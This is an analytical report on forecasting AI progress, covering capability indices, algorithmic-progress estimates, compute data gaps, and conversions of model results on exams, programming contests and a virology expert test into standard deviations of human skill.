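In this formula, C is the model's capability (not compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more index points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

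Rearranging the formula gives a model's distance from a benchmark's difficulty:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Take three models and two benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1, and set the difficulty of the easy benchmark at 100.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested | 100 |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% | 120 |
| New model | not tested | 50% | 140 |

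The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 100. The middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 20 points higher, at 120. It scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 140, 20 points above the middle model's capability. The new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 140. The middle model's two scores therefore place the old and new models 40 points apart, even though those two have no benchmark in common. The formula also predicts that the new model would score about 98% on the easy benchmark.

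The comparison depends heavily on the overlapping results. If the middle model had scored 20% on the hard benchmark, the estimates of that benchmark's difficulty and the new model's capability would both be about 134, even though the new model's score hadn't changed. The example also assumes that both slopes are known. In practice, Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which requires many overlapping results. The original fit used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 80% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score.

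The formula alone doesn't fix a scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its current version reports a range for each model and uses only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Because Epoch AI refits all the capabilities and difficulties together, a new result for one model can shift the capability estimates for others. Fixing two models' values doesn't establish whether ten points represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

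A single capability score can't show what a model specialises in. Claude models do better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their capability scores predict, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. A specialised system can therefore get a low score and still be excellent at its specialty.

### The trend and its forecasting record

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a straight line to the models that set a new record when they appeared. On the paper's original scale, the record rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

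The paper also tests this kind of extrapolation on past data. A line fitted to records up to the start of September 2024 slightly underestimates the following year's records, all set by reasoning models. The researchers chose that date as a hard case because it falls just before reasoning models arrived. However, this is a single test over one year, so its small error is only weak evidence about the accuracy of a three-year forecast.

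In a broader test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four data series and predicted the later part, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On the index, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning were among the best predictors over six months. Several accelerating curves also did well, so the test supports an acceleration more strongly than any particular shape. Another series, built from WeirdML results, showed no acceleration, but it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

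Epoch AI's latest estimate, accessed on 1 September 2026, is a rise of 14 index points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the trend continues, it will reach about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a new record set then.

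The estimated rate depends on how analysts divide the data. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, with scores rising about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. OpenAI released its first reasoning models five months later, so those models may not explain the whole acceleration.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

The index uses neither release dates nor compute, so a forecaster can add compute afterwards and ask how much of the rise it explains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with the same straight line as the observational laws, using F for training compute:

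C = k × ln(F) + b

The researchers first estimate k from a family of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. They then hold k fixed, calculate b for each record-setting model, and measure how fast b rises. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Three families had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. The estimates from the separate families are much further apart:

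| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly reduction in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement. With a lower k, compute explains less of the rise in capability and algorithms explain more, and the exponential magnifies the difference. The researchers are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

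They also estimated k from all models with known compute, which gives a larger sample and a yearly gain of only 2.7-fold, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This estimate is probably too low because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a line to all of them counts some of the gain from algorithms as a gain from compute. Another method is to look directly for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. Its results range from twofold to 400-fold, depending on the level of capability, and the researchers consider it unreliable.

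The earlier central estimate of about threefold a year lies comfortably inside most of these ranges. The choice matters because effective compute includes the algorithmic gain. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and the index rises by 14 points, the conversion rate comes out as follows:

| Assumed yearly algorithmic gain | Growth in effective compute | OOMs a year | Index points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
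| none | 5-fold | 0.7 | 20 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.2 | 12 |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 2.4 | 5.8 |

The same problem affects any estimate stated per OOM of effective compute, including those in standard deviations of human skill. A forecaster who takes the rate of algorithmic progress from one study and the capability slope from another may combine incompatible rows of this table.

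Forecasters can also express a single improvement in terms of training compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same rise in performance without the improvement. For example, if a technique raises a model's score as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, its gain is 10. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg estimated a gain of about 10 for early reasoning models.

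DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. R1 scores 139.7 on the index and DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, a gain of 6.6 points. The LLaMA models give a rough estimate of how much extra compute would produce the same gain. Meta trained the LLaMA 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the larger used ten times the compute, and it scores 15.2 points higher. Between the smallest and largest LLaMA 3.1 models, the score rises by only 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. R1's gain is therefore roughly equivalent to using 2.7 times the compute at the LLaMA 2 rate, or 6.7 times at the LLaMA 3.1 rate.

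Both figures are below ten, but the uncertainty in the index scores is nearly as large as the gain. Reasoning also helps a lot with mathematics but much less with recalling facts, so one multiplier can't describe its effect on every benchmark.

### Where the compute data fail

Saturation can erase the relation between compute and scores. On an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, *Prescriptive Scaling* found that by the third of four periods, extra compute brought little or no gain on any of the six benchmarks except MMLU. The index handles saturation by adding harder benchmarks, but when most models score near zero on a new benchmark, its difficulty is hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cautions that its own difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks may be too high.

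Training on material that resembles the test also raises scores without a matching rise in general skill. *Prescriptive Scaling* checks for this using two mathematics tests. If scores on both follow S-curves in compute, a model's score on one should predict its score on the other, after a transformation that straightens the curves. All the models came out after MATH-500, but only some came out after the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. If developers had trained on the AIME questions, the later models should do better on the AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. The 90 models showed a small difference in that direction, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15).

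This test would detect leaked AIME questions, but it would miss heavy training on competition mathematics, which could raise both scores. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others. That would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is, and would bias a compute curve fitted mostly to open models, which are the ones with public compute figures.

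Compute figures are often missing for closed models, and Epoch AI notes that they are much scarcer than for open models, especially for recent releases. All thirteen record-setting models in its current reasoning trend come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. A forecaster extending a compute curve through 2026 therefore has to guess the compute of the most informative models. At 10 index points per order of magnitude of compute, a guess that is wrong by a factor of three is equivalent to an error of almost 5 points, or about four months of recent progress.

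Even an accurate figure for the final training run may leave out computation that the model benefited from, because developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation) or on text that other models have generated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* removes known distilled models from its main analysis, but developers often don't disclose distillation. The paper raises the possibility that OpenAI partly distilled o3, one of the record-setting models, from GPT-4.5.

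Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward successful attempts, adds computation after pretraining. On a graph of benchmark scores against pretraining compute, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would sit at the same horizontal position, with scores 6.6 points apart. A forecaster could add the operations used for reinforcement learning to the total, but each might not produce the same gain as a pretraining operation, so the same total could produce different gains depending on how it was split between the two.

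Training compute figures also leave out computation at run time. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that uses more computation on each answer, scores 161.7 on the index, compared with 158.7 for GPT-5.5. Their intervals overlap, but three points correspond to two to three months of progress on the current trend. Longer reasoning, more run-time computation and heavier reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months of each other in 2024, so their effects are hard to separate using data from released models.

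For some benchmarks, unrecorded compute seems to matter more than recorded compute. *Prescriptive Scaling* plots the scores of frontier models with known compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, rise clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME show no pattern.

### Dropping compute altogether

A forecaster can avoid all of these gaps by plotting the index against time. Every released model has a known release date, and the trend line captures the combined effect of larger training runs, better algorithms, reinforcement learning and run-time computation. This method is hard to improve on for a forecast of the next year or so, because the separate contributions of these causes don't matter if they all keep growing as they have. Every row in the table of conversion rates gives the same 14 points a year.

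The rows give different forecasts once compute growth or algorithmic progress changes pace. Suppose that growth in raw compute halves, from 0.7 to 0.35 OOMs a year, while the rate of algorithmic progress stays the same. The index would then rise by 7 points a year with no algorithmic progress, by about 10 with a threefold yearly gain, and by 12 with a fiftyfold gain. Over five years, the first and last cases differ by 25 points, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A time trend alone doesn't show which case is right, and extending it unchanged gives 14 points a year.

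It also doesn't show how fast AI would progress with compute held fixed, which a takeoff forecast needs in order to estimate how far better algorithms alone could take AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that rate at about 0.3 of its original units a year, compared with 0.55 for the frontier overall, but the range is 0.1 to 0.5. Those figures also come from a period when compute was growing, and some of the algorithmic discoveries may have depended on the larger experiments this growth allowed.

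## Exams, contests and expert tests: skill gains in human standard deviations

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models only with one another, so its rise of 14 points a year doesn't measure how quickly AI is advancing through the range of human skill. Measuring that requires giving people and models the same test.

The calculation starts with two models' percentiles on one test. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 83rd. Their z-scores are Φ⁻¹(0.40) = −0.25 and Φ⁻¹(0.83) = 0.95, a gain of 1.2 SDs. If GPT-4 had ten times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5 (1 OOM), the slope is 1.2 SDs per OOM. If it had thirty times as much (1.5 OOMs), the slope is 0.8 SDs per OOM.

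### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams

OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 exams written for people and published the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Some of the questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower score. Greenblatt used a few of these exams in his Redwood Research post. GPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so he compared it with a version of GPT-4 that couldn't either.

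| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile (no vision) | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 |
| SAT, average of reading and mathematics | 87th and 70th | 93rd and 89th | 0.5 |
| GRE quantitative (graduate admissions) | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus BC (end of high school) | 0th–7th | 43rd–59th | 1.9 |

The five gains average 1.2 SDs. OpenAI published no figure for GPT-4's training compute, so Greenblatt estimates that GPT-3.5 used about a tenth as much. GPT-3.5 cost about a twentieth as much per token on release, from which he infers that it was roughly a tenth of the size and trained for about as long. That is a somewhat inefficient use of compute, so he puts the effective gap at 10 to 30 times, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs. Dividing 1.2 by this range gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM for these models of 2022 and 2023.

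That range covers only the uncertainty about compute. The gains also differ between exams by a factor of almost four, so the slope for a single exam could be as low as 0.3 (the SAT over 1.5 OOMs) or as high as 1.9 (calculus over 1 OOM). If the five exams were a random sample, the 95% interval for the average gain would be about 0.6 to 1.8 SDs, and the slope could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8.

However, they aren't a random sample. OpenAI's results also include the bar exam, where GPT-3.5 scored at the 10th percentile and GPT-4 at the 90th, a gain of 2.6 SDs. On GRE writing, both models scored at the 54th percentile, so there was no gain. Adding these two exams leaves the average at 1.2 but makes it look much less reliable.

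The calculus figure is imprecise. AP exams award grades from 1 to 5, so OpenAI could report only the range of percentiles that each grade covers. GPT-3.5's grade of 1 puts it in the bottom 7%, and GPT-4's grade of 4 puts it between the 43rd and 59th percentiles. The midpoints of these ranges give a gain of about 1.8 SDs, close to Greenblatt's figure. The gain could be as small as 1.3 SDs, and it has no upper bound because a z-score falls without limit as the percentile approaches zero.

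Calculus also shows the biggest gain of the fifteen AP exams in the report. On eight of them, GPT-4 without vision got the same grade as GPT-3.5. Using midpoints throughout, the average AP gain is about 0.55 SDs. Some of the zero gains are artefacts, because GPT-3.5 already had the top grade on three exams, and on others GPT-4 may have improved without reaching the next grade. Still, replacing calculus with the AP average lowers the five-exam mean from 1.2 to 0.9 SDs, and the slope to between 0.6 and 0.9.

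Exams with finer scales have ceilings too. On GRE verbal, GPT-4 scored 165 out of 170 without vision and 169, about the 99th percentile, with vision. Using the score with vision would raise the gain from 1.4 SDs to 2.0. Greenblatt warns that his verbal figure may be too low for this reason. Rounding percentiles also matters more near the top, where the step from the 98th to the 99th is 0.27 SDs, about eleven times the step from the 50th to the 51st.

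A test can also be too hard to measure a gain. On Codeforces, which hosts live programming contests and rates the contestants, GPT-3.5 had a rating of 260 and GPT-4 had 392. OpenAI reported both only as below the 5th percentile, which isn't precise enough to convert the improvement to standard deviations.

### Reasoning models on programming contests

Later models had Codeforces ratings well within the human range. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives ratings for GPT-4o and the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), also from OpenAI, adds an early version of o3.

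| Model | Rating | Percentile | z-score | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | −1.2 | |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Greenblatt estimates the steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 at about 1 SD each. The published percentiles give 0.9 and 1.7, so his estimate is somewhat low for the second step. The steps may have been more even than the table suggests. A commenter on Qingyu's Codeforces blog noticed that OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of o3 rated o1 at 1891 instead of 1673. Based on the other ratings OpenAI published, 1891 is around the 94th percentile, which would make both steps about 1.3 SDs.

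Greenblatt sees the same gain of about 1 SD per model on the AIME mathematics competition. With one attempt per problem, o1-preview scored 44.6% on the 2024 exams and o1 scored 74.4%. His post gives no human percentiles for these scores, so readers can't redo the conversion to SDs as they can for Codeforces.

Greenblatt prefers SDs to an alternative in which each OOM improves a model's rank among people by a constant factor, partly because the Codeforces gains are much closer to constant in SDs. The share of contestants who were better than the model fell from 38% for o1-preview to 11% for o1 and 0.2% for o3, a factor of 3.5 and then 55. The same steps were 0.9 and 1.7 SDs. With the higher rating for o1, the factors are roughly 6 and 30, and both steps are 1.3 SDs.

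Codeforces ratings aren't normally distributed; the best contestants' ratings are more spread out than a bell curve would predict. One SD therefore corresponds to about 450 rating points between o1-preview and o1, but about 640 between o1 and o3. The gain from o1 to o3 is 2.5 times the gain from o1-preview to o1 in rating points, but only 1.8 times in z-scores. Converting percentiles to z-scores with Φ⁻¹ makes progress look steadier than it does in Codeforces ratings.

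OpenAI estimated the ratings by simulating contests. For o3 it used twelve contests held after the model's training data ended, allowed ten submissions per problem, and found the rating that best explained where the model would have ranked. Contestants earn more points for solving a problem quickly, which favors a model that can work on every problem at once. To reduce this advantage, OpenAI gave o3, for each problem it solved, the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts.

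o3 still had another advantage. OpenAI generated 1,162 solutions to each problem, and a learned scoring function chose which ten to submit. On one problem, only 6 of the solutions were correct. Ten picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function's ten included one, so o3 got credit for the problem.

OpenAI's o1-ioi gives some idea of how much such selection can improve results. OpenAI made the model by training o1 further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. On Codeforces it ranked at the 93rd percentile. Discarding solutions that failed the problem's public tests raised it to the 96th, and a fuller procedure for grouping and ranking solutions raised it to the 98th. That is a gain of about 0.6 SDs with no further training, so it can't be expressed as a gain per unit of added training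 compute.

At the Olympiad, o1-ioi ranked at the 49th percentile, two SDs lower than on Codeforces, because the contestants are each country's best young programmers. o3 later scored 396 points on the same problems, compared with 213 for o1-ioi and a gold medal threshold of about 360. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold, so o3 gained at least 1.4 SDs over o1-ioi among Olympiad contestants, compared with 0.8 SDs on Codeforces. Part of the difference may be because OpenAI used a later version of o3 for the Olympiad problems, but one would also expect a larger gain in SDs when the reference population is more selective.

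### Which compute to divide by

Greenblatt converts the contest gains into a slope by assuming that each step multiplied effective compute for reinforcement learning by ten. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Ord and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* both attribute that increase to the reinforcement-learning stage. Greenblatt has no published figure for the step from o1-preview to o1 but finds a factor of ten plausible. Under these assumptions, the slope is again about 1 SD per OOM, or 1.3 using the published percentiles.

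One reader of the post objected that this leaves out pretraining, which gives a model most of the skills that reinforcement learning then draws out. If o3's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining, and all three models had the same amount of pretraining, then reinforcement learning added only about 1% to o1-preview's pretraining compute and 10% to o1's. Total compute would then have grown much less than tenfold at each step, so the gain per tenfold increase in total compute would be far above 1 SD. The table shows this calculation for a constant gain of 1 SD per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and continues it for two further steps.

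| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Growth in total compute | OOMs of total compute | SDs per OOM of total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 (o1-preview to o1) | 1.09-fold | 0.04 | 27 |
| 0.1 to 1 (o1 to o3) | 1.8-fold | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 1 to 10 | 5.5-fold | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 10 to 100 | 9.2-fold | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Greenblatt replied that his slope is probably only a mild underestimate. He thinks o1 had far less reinforcement learning than was ideal for programming contests, so most of the available gain came from adding more of it. If OpenAI had scaled up pretraining and reinforcement learning together in the best proportion, he expects that each OOM would have given a similar gain. He also conceded that his slope could be an overestimate, because reinforcement learning was easy to scale up and later OOMs may bring smaller gains.

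The reply is more convincing about forecasts than about what happened between o1-preview and o3. A slope of 27 or 3.9 SDs per OOM can't last, because it depends on reinforcement learning being a small part of total compute. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, attributes the recent large increases in reinforcement learning compute to this low starting point and expects further ones to become impractical soon. Epoch AI likewise expects the growth of reasoning training to slow to roughly fourfold a year, the rate at which the largest training runs grow, once it uses as much compute as they do. From then on, each further SD would require close to a full OOM of total compute, even if reinforcement learning kept its past returns.

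Ord gives a reason to doubt that it will keep them. He estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute to answer questions. By that estimate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, such as the step from o1 to o3, improves performance about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

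The denominator could also be the compute-equivalent gain of about 10 that Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates for early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks. On Codeforces, o1 is 2.5 SDs above GPT-4o, so a tenfold gain, or one OOM, would imply 2.5 SDs per OOM. However, this combines a gain in contest programming with a multiplier estimated from other kinds of test. If reasoning training helped more with contest programming than with science questions, the multiplier should be larger and the slope lower.

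### The virology series

Another reader of Greenblatt's post added a series from a test that ranks models against experts, apparently the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, an organisation that tests the biological capabilities of AI models, built the VCT from 322 questions about practical laboratory work in virology. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. The test compares models with specialists in the field, who are a closer fit for Greenblatt's method than a general population of exam takers.

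| Model | Release date used | Score | Expert percentile | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | June 2023 | 16.8% | 43rd | −0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 25.4% | 61st | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | 69th | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th | 0.67 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35.4% | 89th | 1.23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th | 1.55 |

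The reader plotted the z-scores against release dates and found a rise of about 0.90 SDs a year. The first date looks wrong, since OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Moving that point by five months raises the fitted slope to 1.14 SDs a year.

Six points don't determine a line very well. Without the two reasoning models, o1 and o3, the rise is only 0.6 SDs a year with the reader's dates and about 0.85 with the corrected date. Percentiles also don't rise evenly with scores. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7 points higher than the first and gained 0.17 SDs. Then o1 scored only 1.8 points higher than that, about six questions, and gained 0.56 SDs. SecureBio often assigns its experts only some of the questions, so a few more correct answers on those questions can move a model past several experts at once.

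To convert the yearly gain into SDs per OOM, a forecaster divides it by the yearly growth in effective compute, measured in OOMs. Raw training compute grows fivefold a year, but published estimates of algorithmic progress range from no gain to fiftyfold a year, so the result depends on the rate assumed.

| Assumed yearly algorithmic gain | OOMs of effective compute a year | SDs per OOM at 0.90 SDs a year | SDs per OOM at 1.14 SDs a year |
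|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 6-fold | 1.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 50-fold | 2.40 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Within either column, changing the denominator changes the slope by up to a factor of 3.4. This matters about as much as the choice of exam did in the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and much more than using the wrong release date.

Greenblatt assumes that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, which corresponds to the row for a threefold algorithmic gain. The virology slope is then 0.77 or 0.97, near the 0.8 to 1.2 from the exams. That is mildly reassuring, because virologists are a very different reference population from people applying to university. But at a sixfold algorithmic gain, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the virology slope falls below the exam range.

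The yearly growth rates are also industry-wide averages for the largest training runs, and none of the three developers behind the six models is likely to have matched them exactly. The two highest points are reasoning models, whose gains may not be fully included in estimates of algorithmic progress based on pretraining.

### When models pass every expert

Extending the reader's line gives a z-score of about 2.3 in April 2026, or roughly the 99th percentile. That month, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had tested before, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had also outscored all the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54%, again above all the experts, for a model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026.

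These results fit the trend, but they would also fit a much faster one, because the 100th percentile has no finite z-score. A model that beats all 50 experts who take a test is probably above the 98th percentile, or 2 SDs, but it could be at 2.3 SDs or at 5.

The raw scores are weak evidence of a slowdown. Among the six models in the series, a gain of about 15 percentage points corresponds to a gain of 1 SD. If that ratio held at higher scores, GPT-5.5 would be at about 2.1 SDs and GPT-5.6 Sol at about 2.2. The gain in the year after o3 would then be a little over 0.5 SDs, well below 0.90. This estimate is unreliable because the questions that models still get wrong may be harder than the ones they have mastered, some of them may have faulty answer keys, and SecureBio may not have tested the newer and older models under the same conditions.

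Scores for the same model can also differ between reports. On World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. In the later report, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. On the VCT, a six-point difference would equal 0.4 SDs, most of the apparent gain in the year after o3.

The newer expert tests became saturated at about the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. On one of them, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a score of 33% beats the median expert, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists thirteen open-weight models that scored between 43% and 59%. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher described many of the field's tests as pretty much saturated.

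SecureBio also publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines its tests by the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index and can keep rising after models have passed the experts. The index is measured in points, not SDs. A forecaster could estimate how many points correspond to one SD from older models with expert percentiles below the 100th. Applying that rate to GPT-5.5 and its successors would assume that it holds above the best expert, where there are no human scores to check it against.

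## How few benchmarks record the spread of human scores

Expert percentiles like those for the virology test are uncommon. Benchmark developers may publish no human results, a single average, the best or combined result of a group, or every test-taker's score. A forecaster can calculate a z-score only from the full set of scores.

### What current benchmarks publish

| Test | Task | Published human results | Enough for a z-score? |
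|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | repairing real software | none | no |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in dozens of subjects | none | no |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | expert average of about 70% | no |
| OSWorld | operating a desktop computer | average of about 72% | no |
| ARC-AGI-2 | visual puzzles | average of about 60%; at least two solvers for every puzzle | not from these figures |
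| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | eight teams averaged about 19% and together solved about 35% | not for individuals |
| Virology Capabilities Test | practical laboratory virology | expert percentiles | yes, up to the best expert |
| Codeforces | programming contests | ratings of all contestants | yes |
| LSAT | law school admission | a percentile for each score | yes |
| Plastic surgery in-service exam | knowledge of surgeons in training | a percentile for each score | yes |

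Most of the tests with full distributions of human scores are ones that people already had a reason to take. For GPQA Diamond, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites an expert average from Epoch AI.

The combined score of several people or teams is easy to misread as the score of one very good person. A model that solved 30% of the FrontierMath contest problems would have beaten the average team but not the combined score of all eight teams, and neither comparison gives its rank among mathematicians.

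*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a "significant gap between current LLM capabilities and the expert human frontier" but reports no human score. *ReThinker* (2026) puts the average accuracy of human experts on the exam above 90% but gives no source. Nobody is an expert in all of the exam's dozens of subjects, so if the figure has any basis, it probably describes specialists answering questions in their own fields.

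Even a full distribution of human scores can be too coarse, as it was for the AP grades. About 15% of AP Biology candidates get the top grade. GPT-4 got it too, so the *GPT-4 Technical Report* places it at only the 85th percentile, or 1.0 SD above the mean.

### How researchers produce a human baseline

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, so at most about a third could have reported the spread of human scores. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

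Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred human baselines in 2025. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, summarise the problems as small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) notes that a surprising number of evaluations claim to measure human-like performance without any human data. In the paper's own tests, people's answers to questions from common benchmarks often disagreed with the labels treated as correct.

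The meaning of a human score depends on whose answers researchers collected and how they combined them. According to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), some researchers average the scores of several judges, others take a majority vote, and others measure how often annotators agree. An "expert" score may come from researchers who helped build the dataset. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* traces "human performance" on ImageNet, an influential image-recognition benchmark, to one graduate student.

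*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which models soon passed the human baseline. On one task, four native speakers answered 166 questions. On several others, five paid workers answered random samples of 100. The researchers combined the answers by majority vote. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour.

Using a majority vote as the human baseline hides the spread of individual scores and also raises the baseline. If five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and make independent errors, their majority answer is correct 94% of the time. A model that scored 90% would be below "human performance" even though it beat every person in the group.

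Guidelines for benchmark developers do little to fix this. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, one of which is whether the developers report a human performance level, but a single average meets that criterion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for human performance statistics and any differences between the human and AI tests. But it accepts a mean without further explanation, so a developer can comply without reporting the standard deviation a forecaster needs to calculate a z-score.

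### GPT-4 against four groups of bar-exam takers

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, shows how much a percentile depends on the reference population. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and placed that score at the 90th percentile. The exam's organisers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's 90th percentile matches a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the February exam have failed before, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers. Martínez then compared the same GPT-4 score with the scores of other groups. The table adds the z-score for each percentile.

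| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th (1.28) | 95th (1.64) | 69th (0.50) |
| July candidates | 68th (0.47) | 86th (1.08) | 48th (−0.05) |
| First-time candidates | 62nd (0.31) | 79th (0.81) | 42nd (−0.20) |
| Those who passed | 45th (−0.13) | 69th (0.50) | 15th (−1.04) |

GPT-4 falls by 1.4 SDs between the first row and the last, although its answers are the same. The earlier exam comparisons gave a rough rate of 1 SD per OOM of effective compute, so this drop is equivalent to more than an OOM. A forecaster would get a different date for when AI will match a typical lawyer depending on which chart they used.

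The lower rows are estimates. For the July figure, Martínez used another Illinois chart, which predates the state's adoption of the uniform exam. For first-timers, he assumed a bell curve and estimated its mean and SD from published averages and pass rates. He then removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, to represent qualified lawyers. (His abstract gives 48th for this group, the value his conversion table lists for a score of 300.) The researchers behind the original test reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

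The gain over GPT-3.5, which scored 213, also depends on the group. It is 2.4 SDs among first-timers, 2.8 among July candidates and 3.3 among February candidates. GPT-3.5 was at the 1st or 2nd percentile in each group. At percentiles that low, rounding to a whole number can shift the z-score by several tenths, so some of these differences may be due to rounding.

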